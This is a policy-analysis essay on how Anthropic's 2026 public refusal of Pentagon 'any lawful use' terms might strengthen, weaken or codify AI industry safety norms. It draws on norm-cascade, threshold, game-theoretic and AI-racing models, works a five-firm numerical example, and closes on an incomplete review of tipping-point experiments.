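# How public confrontations between AI labs and governments affect the industry's safety norms

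## Confrontations, safety norms and how to tell whether they change

Companies that develop advanced AI models publish limits on how customers may use them, and on how the companies themselves will test and release them. Governments are among those customers, and a government sometimes asks a company to drop a limit. If the two sides settle the request privately, nobody else may learn of it. A public confrontation is an open dispute in which the company refuses and both sides know that others are watching. The company's competitors have particular reason to watch, since they sell similar models and may have published similar limits. They can join the refusal, stay silent or take the contract. Accommodation means accepting some or all of the terms that another company has refused. It is not obvious whether a refusal makes the rest of the industry more or less willing to keep its own limits.

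In the leading example, from February 2026, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) wanted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to accept an "any lawful use" term. Such a clause, also worded "all lawful purposes", lets the government use a model for anything legal, with no further limits from the supplier. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), refused to give up exclusions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The next day the president ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that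 a supplier endangers national security systems, which can bar it from military contracts. Shortly before the refusal, Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety*, an editorial-style analysis, had said that Google, OpenAI and xAI could "step in and profit or stand with Anthropic". xAI had by then reportedly agreed to let the military use its model Grok in classified settings without restrictions.

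### Norms and commitments

Anthropic was defending a safety commitment, meaning a limit or duty to which one company has publicly bound itself. A safety norm is an expectation, shared among AI companies and backed by approval or blame, about which safety limits a responsible company keeps. The idea comes from the study of how states behave. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes a norm as a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity, and observes that people recognize a breach by the disapproval or stigma it attracts.

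A declaration does not create a norm. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, gives the example of commercial cyber espionage, which the US government condemned, but a norm against it began to form only when China, the United Kingdom and other G20 countries signed on. Similarly, four AI companies with similar sentences in their policies may share a norm or may just have made separate commitments. If they share a norm, then when one company deletes its sentence, the others object, or the company at least feels obliged to explain itself.

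Commitments also differ in what they restrict. Usage limits, such as a ban on mass domestic surveillance, restrict what customers may do with a model. Development commitments, such as a promise to pause if safeguards are inadequate, govern when the company will train or release a model. Companies usually put development commitments in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on testing for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards those capabilities require.

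A single count of "safety commitments" would mislead, because a company can hold firm on usage limits while loosening its promises about development. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, for example, was about usage limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that version 3 of the company's framework removed its unilateral pause commitments, though Anthropic gave extensive public reasoning for the change.

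### Means of pressure and means of reply

A government's mildest option is to buy from someone else, and Amodei accepted that the Pentagon has the right to choose its contractors. Exclusion from procurement goes further, because it can also limit what other contractors buy from the company. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, identifies two US statutes that allow such exclusion. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act can cover all federal contracts, while section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code covers defense contracts. Before the Anthropic dispute, the only publicly reported use of either statute was a September 2025 order against Acronis AG, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties, which applied only to intelligence contracts.

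Pressure can spread to a company's customers too. Hegseth claimed that his order would stop the Pentagon from contracting with any firm that did business with Anthropic. The law firm Willkie (2026) concluded that this went beyond the statute, which covers only products and services bound for the Pentagon, but it could not rule out threats against firms that kept working with Anthropic. Worried customers may therefore leave before a court settles the question.

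Governments can also compel companies to act. The Defense Production Act authorizes the president to allocate materials and services and to require companies to accept and perform contracts. During the Korean War, the government used it to ration aluminum and copper, according to another Lawfare analysis. In 2016, a court ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a locked iPhone. Investigations burden companies with demands for documents and testimony well before any finding of wrongdoing. Secret orders forbid the recipient to disclose them, so rivals never hear of a company's resistance and can't follow its example.

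A company under pressure can bargain for narrower terms, give way, or refuse and lose the business. It can also make refusal less disruptive, as Anthropic did by offering to help the military switch suppliers. It can challenge a compulsory order on legal grounds. Experts cited in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* said a company can object if it does not already make the product or considers the terms unreasonable.

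Litigation is the costlier response, and Anthropic chose it after receiving the designation letter, as *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) announced. A district judge found one designation unlawful and a violation of the company's constitutional rights (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). An appeals panel then upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing in October (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

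### Reinforcement, undercutting and codification

Under the reinforcement hypothesis, a company's refusal makes rivals more willing to hold the same limit. They see that a company can turn down a powerful customer and survive, and they would face shame for publicly accepting the terms it refused. Just Security argued that if safety commitments collapse whenever a powerful enough customer objects, the loss of credibility will taint every later claim these companies make about governing themselves. It also argued that the scarcity of frontier models gives their makers bargaining leverage, but only if they act together.

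Research on norms offers a reason why one refusal might lead to several. According to the literature summarized in *Norms* (Dal Mastio and Panizza, 2026), actors tend to follow a norm when they expect others both to comply and to approve of compliance. Each actor then has a threshold, the number or share of others that must act before it will. If enough thresholds are low, the result can be a norm cascade, in which each adoption makes the next more likely until most of the group has adopted the norm.

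The undercutting hypothesis starts from the same facts but predicts the opposite, because when one company refuses, its rivals can take the business. At the time of the ultimatum, Claude was the only model integrated into the military's classified systems, and the Pentagon was courting competitors to take its place. Just Security argued that a rival would be wrong to accept, but conceded that accepting could look commercially rational because it offered large, stable contracts and political goodwill. An executive could also reason that the Pentagon will deploy AI anyway, so it would be better for it to use the company's own. Here conditional compliance favors signing, since a company that expects its rivals to sign has less reason to hold out.

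Penalties strengthen this effect if rivals see them as a sign of what they would face for refusing too. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that blacklisting Anthropic would signal to many other companies what the government is willing to do. Anthropic told the appeals court that the panel's ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A refusal's effect on rivals may therefore depend heavily on what happens to the company that refused, which can take months of litigation to become clear.

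People who favor accommodation would not call it erosion, because they think the elected government should decide, within the law, how the military uses its tools, and that a supplier oversteps by adding its own limits. President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", in a post that ASIS International's *Legal Report* quotes. Two Google executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, made a gentler case for partnership when the company revised its AI principles in February 2025. They wrote that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security (Fortune, 2025). A rival that signs may therefore be following a different norm about responsible conduct. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions and defended only two exceptions.

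A third possibility is codification, in which a limit moves from company policy into law. Finnemore points out that many professional norms in cybersecurity began as best practices and later became law. Company limits and the law are closely linked in the Pentagon dispute because an "any lawful use" term permits whatever the law permits. Amodei argued that some AI-driven mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up. If Congress prohibited that surveillance, the limit would still apply even if every company accepted the Pentagon's term. According to MeriTalk, Senator Elissa Slotkin's proposed AI Guardrails Act would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to authorize nuclear launches, among other restrictions.

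A limit can become law whichever way a confrontation affects rival companies. Even if companies abandon the limit one after another, that might persuade legislators that only a statute will work. A statute also does not prove that anyone shares the belief behind it. Finnemore points out that Saudi Arabia has signed the international convention against discrimination against women.

### Four measures

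*Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) observes that international relations scholars disagree about how to measure a norm's strength, and that their choice of measure has often led them to competing conclusions. Dal Mastio and Panizza describe one scheme with four indicators: acceptance in treaties or discourse, third-party reactions to violations, compliance, and incorporation into institutions. For AI companies, these translate fairly directly into what rivals say, what contracts include and how companies act under pressure. A fifth indicator, duration, is needed because a limit can satisfy the other four for a month and then disappear.

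Public statements are informative even though they are easy to make. Finnemore and Sikkink treat justifications as evidence of a norm. The United States explained at length why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do without an emerging norm against mines. Similarly, when a company signs a contested contract and then insists that it still opposes mass surveillance, its insistence suggests that there is a norm against such surveillance.

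An objection's effect on a norm also depends on its content. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) argues that disputes over how a norm applies in a given situation usually make it more precise, while disputes over whether it is valid at all tend to weaken it. *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion, but adds that even disputes over application must not become permanent. A rival that asks what counts as "autonomous" is disputing application, while one that says suppliers have no business limiting a lawful customer is disputing the validity of supplier-set limits, even if it dislikes mass surveillance.

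Contracts are stronger evidence than statements, provided that outsiders can read them. The exact wording matters, because a ban on "unlawful surveillance" adds no restriction to a contract that allows "any lawful use", while a ban on mass domestic surveillance, whether or not it is legal, does. Even a strong clause may be hard to enforce. Just Security noted that a supplier has no practical way to audit how its model is used inside classified military systems.

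A company's conduct under pressure shows whether it will accept losses to keep a limit it has set. A ban that no customer has challenged reveals little, because the company has lost nothing by keeping it. However, a single breach is weaker evidence of a norm's erosion than it seems. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that a breach may even strengthen a norm if the offender claims a special exception or others condemn the breach. They see real erosion when non-compliance becomes widespread and people stop calling it non-compliance.

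How long a lab keeps a limit can be a misleading measure of its safety norms, because some limits are meant to expire. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons largely because he considered current models too unreliable, and he allowed that such weapons may prove critical to national defense. If Anthropic dropped that limit after a real gain in reliability, it would be acting consistently with its original reasoning. He objected to mass domestic surveillance because he considered it incompatible with democratic values, and no technical progress would answer that objection.

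| Measure | Sign of reinforcement | Sign of undercutting | Sign of codification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What rivals say | They endorse the limit, or excuse their own departures from it | They deny that suppliers should set such limits | They ask legislators to set one rule for everyone |
| What their contracts say | Contracts exclude the disputed uses even where these are legal | Contracts permit any lawful use and stop there | Contracts permit any lawful use, but statutes now forbid the disputed uses |
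| What they do under pressure | Another company accepts a loss to keep the limit | Companies drop the limit when the government asks | Companies and agencies point to the statute |
| How long the limit lasts | It survives renewals and changes of government | It lapses at the next renewal or policy revision | It lasts until repeal |

### The missing comparison case

If most rivals have weaker limits a year after a refusal, the refusal may have caused this, or the limits may have been weakening already. For AI companies the second is a serious alternative explanation, at least for military work. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy without announcing it, The Intercept (2024) reported; the company said it had rewritten the page to make it clearer. That November, *The new 'land grab' for AI companies* (Hays, 2024) described a rush for military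 contracts by companies from Meta to OpenAI. In February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for systems whose primary purpose is surveillance, according to Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025). All of this happened at least a year before Anthropic's refusal.

Development commitments show a similar pattern. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced individual commitments through twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven developers. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share was 78 percent for revisions completed before 1 January 2026 and 72 percent for later ones. Because the share was already slightly higher before 2026, the later revisions alone don't show that the Pentagon dispute led companies to make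 these changes.

Zhu's figures leave out 173 newly added commitments and rest on few revisions, and language models did much of the coding, with no second human coder. The January date is when a California transparency law took effect and is unrelated to the dispute. The figures still establish that a fall in commitments after February 2026 would not, on its own, be evidence against refusals.

Nobody can observe the ideal comparison, which is the same industry in the same year without the refusal. According to Amodei, the Pentagon would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use", so rivals would probably have faced the demand even if Anthropic had signed. xAI's reported agreement came before Amodei's statement of 26 February, so it cannot be a response to that statement, though it may have been a response to the standoff already under way. The penalties followed the refusal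 within a day, so it is hard to separate the effect of Anthropic's example from the effect of its punishment. When companies quietly accommodate governments, there is seldom a record of it.

One partial substitute is to check whether the pace or direction of change shifted after the refusal, not just whether limits changed. Another is to compare companies that wanted Pentagon contracts with companies that did not. A third is to compare the disputed limits with others that the same company kept and no government had challenged. If rivals' clauses on surveillance and weapons changed direction after February 2026 while their other policies kept changing as before, the confrontation would be a much more plausible cause.

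## What models of norm spread and competition predict

We can't observe what would have happened in 2026 without Anthropic's refusal, but formal models can help narrow down what to look for. Theories of how norms spread mostly explain why one refusal might lead to others, while theories of competition mostly explain why other labs might not follow. Researchers developed many of these models to study treaties, riots or chain stores, so applying them to AI contracts takes some adaptation.

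### From persuasion to habit

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalization, each driven by a different mechanism. During emergence, norm entrepreneurs (people with strong views about proper conduct) try to persuade a critical mass of actors. One of them, Henry Dunant, helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. During the cascade, other actors follow the leaders because they want to look legitimate, to belong, or to think well of themselves. After internalization, people rarely discuss the norm, just as few now debate whether women should vote.

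Norms spread slowly as they emerge and much faster once they cascade. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years, from 1848 to 1930, to reach twenty states, and some 48 countries adopted it in the next twenty years. About 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines by May 1997, and 124 had joined the treaty by the end of that year. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest, based on cases like these, that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before a third of all states have adopted it.

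In an industry with five leading labs, a lab needs only one ally to reach a third, but which labs adopt the norm also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm's goal is compromised without it, as with France and Britain, which both produced land mines. Each country that stops laying mines spares some people even if others continue, whereas a government that wants an unrestricted model needs only one capable supplier. Nearly every leading lab is therefore critical to a usage limit, and a limit that four of the five follow may still fail to prevent the use it prohibits.

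A cascade can continue despite powerful opponents. The United States declined to join the mine treaty, and the ban spread anyway. The political scientist Petrova argues that the norms against land mines and cluster munitions spread partly because great powers opposed them. This would support the reinforcement hypothesis, but the analogy is loose because the Pentagon opposes the disputed limits and is also a large customer of the companies deciding whether to adopt them.

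Punishing people who promote a norm can also help it spread. Suffragettes chained themselves to fences and refused to pay taxes, and Finnemore and Sikkink regard such acts as powerful tools for norm entrepreneurs, especially when they lead to ostracism or legal penalties. A company that loses contracts because it keeps a safety limit has shown that it is committed to that limit. Economists who study deterrence expect the same penalty to hinder the norm's spread, as explained below.

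Whether a limit spreads may also depend on its content. Finnemore and Sikkink report a claim by Keck and Sikkink that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to effect is short. A ban on fully autonomous weapons fits this description fairly well, but a promise to pause training if safeguards are inadequate does not, because the harm is uncertain and many steps away. Richard Price disputes such arguments on the grounds that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons, yet only they attracted such a prohibition.

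The life cycle model describes how norms succeed better than it predicts which ones will. Finnemore and Sikkink say that scholars have no theoretical account of why norms reach a tipping point, and that many emerging norms never reach one. The temperance movement shared many organizers with the campaigns for suffrage and against slavery but never reached a tipping point.

### How one changed threshold stops a cascade

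*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) offers a mechanism for tipping. It assumes that each person chooses between two actions, and that the benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others choose each one. Joining a riot, for example, becomes safer as the crowd grows, because the police are less likely to catch any given rioter. A person's threshold is the crowd size at which the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks.

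Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must riot before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends with one participant. Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

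More generally, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is at most x, and r(t) the share who have joined by time t. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops where F(r) = r. A small change in the spread of thresholds can greatly change the final share. For 100 people with normally distributed thresholds and a mean of 25, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six as the standard deviation increases to about 12.2. Just past that value, it jumps to nearly 100, even though the mean threshold is still 25.

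With only five companies, a gap in their thresholds could easily stop refusals from spreading. If one lab refuses and the other four stay quiet, all four may be indifferent to the limit, or three of them may each be waiting for one more company to refuse. An observer who sees only the outcome can't tell which. If four labs refuse, some may have joined only because it had become safe, and their refusals would not amount to a shared norm.

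Granovetter adds that people weigh some examples more heavily than others. Suppose someone with a threshold of 50 percent sees 48 of 100 people rioting, and 15 of the rioters are among the 20 people he knows. If he counts each acquaintance twice, he perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and joins. A lab may likewise give much more weight to what its closest competitor does than to what a smaller firm does. Labs may also differ in how much they have to lose. Granovetter expects teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it, and a lab that depends on federal goodwill for contracts or permits is in a similar position.

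### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Thresholds describe when a company would join, and game theory helps explain whether it would want to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by signing, whether or not its rival signs, although both labs are better off if both refuse than if both sign. In an assurance game, each lab prefers to refuse if it is confident that the other will too. The payoffs below are invented. The two games differ only in whether a lab gains by signing when its rival refuses.

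| One lab's payoff | Both refuse | It signs, rival refuses | Both sign | It refuses, rival signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Assurance game | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In an assurance game, a public refusal can help just by showing rivals that another lab will hold firm. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, rivals learn only that a contract is available, and they will take it unless a binding rule forbids it or signing carries a penalty.

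Which game labs are playing depends on the net value of being the only signatory. A prisoner's dilemma is more likely if the contract is exclusive or leads to much other government work, or if the lab adopted the limit mainly for appearances. It is less likely if staff would resign and customers would leave. It also matters whether labs can see what their rivals have agreed to, since a company that would gladly join a common refusal may still sign if it suspects that a competitor has secretly signed.

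Whether development commitments hold depends partly on how dangerous the technology is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyzes two firms that choose how fast to advance. If either moves the capability frontier beyond what safety research can support, both risk a disaster that ends their profits. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, and two firms that start level at the safety threshold cannot sustain permanent joint restraint. At intermediate hazard, both racing and restraint are equilibria, much as in an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly finds that when disaster risk is high relative to profits, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they cannot monitor each other well, however, the outcome is a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give way.

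These results do not carry over directly to usage limits. Mass surveillance by one government would not destroy every lab's profits, so the shared loss would have to come from something else, such as a collapse of public trust in the whole industry. Labs that doubt trust would collapse have less reason to see the Pentagon's offer as an assurance game.

Falling standards alone do not show which game the companies are playing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a race to the bottom in which all companies invest less in safety than they would prefer while their relative positions stay about the same. This is the bad outcome of a prisoner's dilemma, but it can also occur in an assurance game if each company expects the others to cut corners. Granovetter objects more broadly that two-player games treat everyone as having the same preferences. Some labs may refuse whatever the others do, some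 may sign whatever the others do, and only those in between may be waiting for assurance.

### The number of rivals and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between teams.

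If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each picks the safety level s = μ/(en), where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them, or full safety if that figure exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls as teams or enmity increase, and rises with μ, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners. With μ = 2 and maximum enmity (e = 1), two teams take full precautions, while five choose a safety level of 0.4 and face a 60 percent chance of disaster.

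Information makes the race more dangerous in most cases. For two teams with the same μ and e, the chance of disaster rises from zero with no information to a third when each team knows only its own capability, and to about 42 percent when all capabilities are public. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. But with low enmity and low μ, public information can be safer than private information. When each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut precautions and a weak team becomes less likely to win.

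This is compatible with the assurance game, where information about rivals is helpful, because the two models concern different information. Knowing that a rival will keep its limits can make a lab more willing to keep its own, but knowing that a rival has nearly caught up can make it less willing. A public confrontation mainly reveals what a company will and won't accept, though if the government names an eager replacement, it also reveals that a rival is close behind.

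*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the advantage of common rules over individual restraint. In a scenario with three labs, the labs race through a dangerous period of rapid progress in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a rule held them all to the same pace, they would jointly choose to take 69 months, and the chance would fall to 6 percent. When racing, each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds but gets the full benefit of its better odds of winning the commercial prize. These figures are the scenario's assumptions and the results that follow from them, not forecasts.

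One lab slowing down alone achieves much less, since its rivals slow only part of the way and may even speed up. When one lab falls back, the others have better odds of winning and so more to lose from a catastrophe, but each extra month of lead also improves their odds by more. For small changes, Gan finds that rivals slow down only if the prize, divided by what a lab keeps if it doesn't win, exceeds N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs. That ratio has to exceed 3 with three labs and 15 with five. On this account, labs are less likely to follow one lab's restraint when there are more of them competing.

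In the main version of Gan's model, labs also race harder when there are more of them. With two labs, each puts 11 percent of its computing power into capability research; with three, the share is 50 percent, and with four, 95 percent. If each additional lab brings its own full hazard, this share can fall as labs are added, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a race reduces safety research by leaving less time for it at each level of capability and drawing labor away from it. An experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), linked unsafe development to opponents' behavior, position in the race and early momentum, though in exploratory analyses.

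All these models concern how companies develop AI, not what they let customers do with it. A dispute over usage limits can still affect the development race if it raises the value of government business or makes labs more hostile to one another. A lab that loses a contract to a rival may well become less willing to coordinate with that rival on anything else.

### Making an example of the first refuser

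A government that punishes a supplier may lose the model it prefers. If no other supplier were watching, the government might do better to back down. In the 1970s and 1980s, economists studied a similar puzzle about a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of several towns. If a competitor enters, the store can share the market or start a costly price war. One might expect the store to fight early entrants to deter the rest.

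The economist Reinhard Selten showed that this intuition fails if everybody knows the store's true interests. In the last town, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it will share the market. The competitor in the second-to-last town knows that a fight there could not change this, so it enters too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the store never fights.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, show that the threat becomes credible again if competitors see a small chance that the store enjoys fighting. Even a store that hates price wars then has reason to start one, because a single concession would prove that it is weak and encourage the others to enter. In their example, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough to keep competitors out as long as more than ten encounters remain. The result also holds for a single competitor with repeated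 chances to enter.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reach a similar conclusion even though the store in their model always loses by fighting in any single town. The result requires several potential entrants and some doubt about how the store will behave. The store will accept greater losses to build a fearsome reputation when its future is longer and it cares more about that future. As the doubt shrinks toward zero, fights become very rare, but the threat of them still deters entry. An industry with few public confrontations may therefore still be intimidated by the threat of them.

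In terms of the chain-store model, a government that buys AI is like the chain store, and a lab that refuses its terms is like a competitor entering the market. The government expects to make many more demands of AI companies and other contractors, so it has a reason to punish the first lab that refuses, even if doing so also hurts the government. If other labs then hesitated to refuse, their hesitation would be little evidence of their views on surveillance or weapons. The model also predicts that the first to refuse will be a company that values its limit enough to accept near-certain punishment.

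Such a company may also have a reputation to protect, because if it gives way once, every later customer will press it harder. Kreps and Wilson also analyze this case, which becomes a game of "chicken" in which both sides keep fighting at a loss, each hoping the other will give in. Each time one side resists, the other becomes more likely to believe that it will never give in. Deterrence by example is weakest here, because rivals may watch for a long time without learning which side is stronger.

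The analogy is imperfect because a judge may block a government's penalty, whereas a chain store can always start a price war. If a judge does so, rival labs would learn that the government is willing to punish a lab, but not that it can.

### Five firms and one contract

A small example shows how thresholds and punishment fit together. Suppose a government offers the same contract to five firms, on terms that require each to drop a limit. A firm refuses if

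v − c − P/k ≥ 0,

where v is the value it puts on the limit, c is what the contract is worth to it, P is the total punishment the government can inflict, and k is the number of refusers including the firm itself. Let c = 4 for every firm. Firms A to E value the limit at 13, 7, 6.5, 6.2 and 1. The table gives each firm's threshold, as a number of other refusers.

| Firm | Value of the limit (v) | Threshold at P = 2 | Threshold at P = 5.5 | Threshold at P = 8 |
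|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 6.5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 6.2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| E | 1 | Never refuses | Never refuses | Never refuses |

At P = 2, A, B, C and D would each refuse even if alone, because 4 + 2 = 6 is less than the value each puts on the limit. If they announced their decisions one after another, an observer could easily mistake this for a cascade started by A.

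At P = 5.5, A's example does matter. B would not refuse alone, since 7 − 4 − 5.5 is negative. Once A has refused, B's share of the punishment falls to 2.75, less than the 3 it gains by keeping the limit rather than the contract. With A and B refusing, C and D can follow. But if B valued the limit at 6.7 instead of 7, it would not refuse, and neither would C or D. As in Granovetter's riot example, a small change in one participant's preferences has a large effect, here cutting the number of refusers from four to one.

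At P = 8, A still comes out 1 ahead by refusing, but nobody follows, because B would bear a punishment of 4 for a gain of 3. But if all four firms refused at once, each would bear only 2, and none would gain by backing down. The same firms with the same preferences thus have two stable outcomes, one refuser or four, and they need a way to coordinate to reach the second.

The larger group is fragile. D has only 0.2 to spare, so the government could win it over by raising the value of D's contract from 4 to 4.3. The remaining three would then bear about 2.67 each, which is more than C's gain of 2.5, so C would sign. B's share would then rise to 4, and B would sign as well. A would be alone again, although the government had improved its offer to only one firm. Granovetter calls a similar process, in which each departure leads to others, a "reverse bandwagon".

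These results depend on the assumption that refusers share the punishment. That is plausible if a government has limited political capital or cannot do without several suppliers at once. It is less plausible if officials can easily issue a separate order against each company. If every refuser faced the full P, only A would refuse at 5.5 or 8, and the number of other refusers would make no difference. If instead A bore the whole punishment and the government was then unwilling to punish anyone else, B, C and D could all refuse at no risk. The next company's decision depends on the punishment it expects, and a government can raise that expectation by making an example of A.

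The example also fixes c, although a contract may become more valuable as competitors withdraw. If c rose by 0.5 for each rival that refused, B would no longer follow A at P = 5.5, because 7 − 4.5 − 2.75 is slightly below zero. The example fixes v too, which leaves out the persuasion and shame that Finnemore and Sikkink emphasize. A firm whose employees admired A's stand might value the limit more. In the example, firms also see one another's choices, consider only the present contract and must either accept or refuse, whereas real companies negotiate in private and can accept part of a demand.

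### How signing can spread

The government's preferred term can spread in the same way. E never refuses in the example, so the government always has at least one supplier, much as the Pentagon already had xAI. One willing supplier may not be enough, though, because its model may be worse or officials may not want to depend on a single company. Each additional company that signs makes the next refuser easier to replace, so the government loses less by punishing that refuser and can punish it more severely.

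Suppose the government can inflict a total punishment of only 5.5 while E is its sole supplier, but 8 once it has a second. A, B, C and D are all refusing when D's new management decides to sign. At 5.5, the other three would each have borne about 1.83 and kept refusing. At 8, they each bear about 2.67, so C signs, and B follows when its share rises to 4. If having four suppliers lets the government raise the punishment above 9, A signs too. The cascade now runs toward signing the contract, although only D has changed its view of the limit.

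How easily a lab can be replaced therefore matters separately from how many rivals it has. Five labs provide little competition if only one has a model that works in classified systems, as was true of Anthropic at the time of the ultimatum. They provide much more once the others have clearance and working software. A lab that refuses can also change how easily it can be replaced. By offering to help the military switch suppliers, Anthropic may have made its refusal easier for the Pentagon to punish.

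Signatures may also change opinions. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that a new norm always competes with existing ones. Officials who favor accommodation can praise companies that sign and criticize those that refuse, and each signature makes the officials' view of responsible conduct look more normal.

### When each hypothesis should win

Reinforcement should prevail if a second important lab is ready to refuse soon after the first, before the government has found substitutes. The punishment must also weaken as more companies refuse, and the contract must not be so valuable to the last remaining supplier that it outweighs this benefit. Visible, specific limits help because rivals can see whether a competitor is keeping them. Labs would probably refuse roughly in order of how much they value the limit, with hesitant labs joining only after others did. If they all refused at once and would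 have done so anyway, the first refusal probably contributed little.

Undercutting should prevail if the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, or in an assurance game where no lab is willing to be the second to refuse. Either situation is more likely when several labs can do the work and the government can punish each refuser in full. Secret contracts make undercutting more likely still, because each lab has to guess what its rivals have accepted. The clearest sign of undercutting would be a lab that kept the limit until a rival signed, then gave it up and said it could no longer hold out alone. A lab that never valued the limit, like E, would have signed anyway, so its signature is not evidence that the refusal backfired.

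Labs in a prisoner's dilemma have reason to welcome a law that codifies a limit for all of them, because each would drop the limit on its own but prefers everyone keeping it to everyone dropping it. Gan's comparison of one lab's restraint with a common rule suggests the same for development commitments. But a legislature has to want the law too, and these models don't explain why it would, especially if the government that dislikes the limit can block the bill. A refusal could help by drawing attention to the gap in the law.

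The hypotheses may also hold at different times. A penalty can stop a cascade while rivals expect the penalty to last, and the cascade can start again if a court strikes the penalty down. In the example, such a ruling would lower P from 8 to 5.5, enough to bring in B, C and D even if their views of the limit stayed the same. If they had signed long contracts before the ruling, it would come too late to bring them in.

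## What experiments and studies of voluntary codes show

Researchers can't observe a real company's threshold, but in a laboratory they can set the incentives and watch whether a few dissenters change what everyone else does. The subjects, however, are students and online volunteers playing for small sums. Studies of voluntary codes follow real companies over years, but the researchers can't control who joins or why.

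### A committed minority in a naming game

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw the same picture of a face. In each round, the software paired players at random, and both typed a name for the face at the same time. Each player gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents otherwise. Players saw only their partner's answer and did not know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

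Confederates of the researchers then began entering a different name, and kept to it whatever happened. In five groups they made up less than 25 percent of the players, and by the end only 6 percent of the other players, on average, were using the new name. In the other five groups they made up 25 to 31 percent, and most of each group adopted the new name. The largest minority that failed was 21 percent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 percent. In one pair of groups, the one that adopted the new name had only one more confederate than the one that didn't.

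Ten groups is a small sample, and Centola and colleagues warn that 25 percent is not a universal value. In their model, people choose whichever name they have seen most often in recent rounds. If players remember about 12 encounters, which fits the subjects' behavior, the tipping point is close to 24 percent. It falls to a little over 10 percent if they remember only four, and rises to about 40 percent if they remember 100. A minority of less than 10 percent can also be enough if the new name pays twice as much as the old one.

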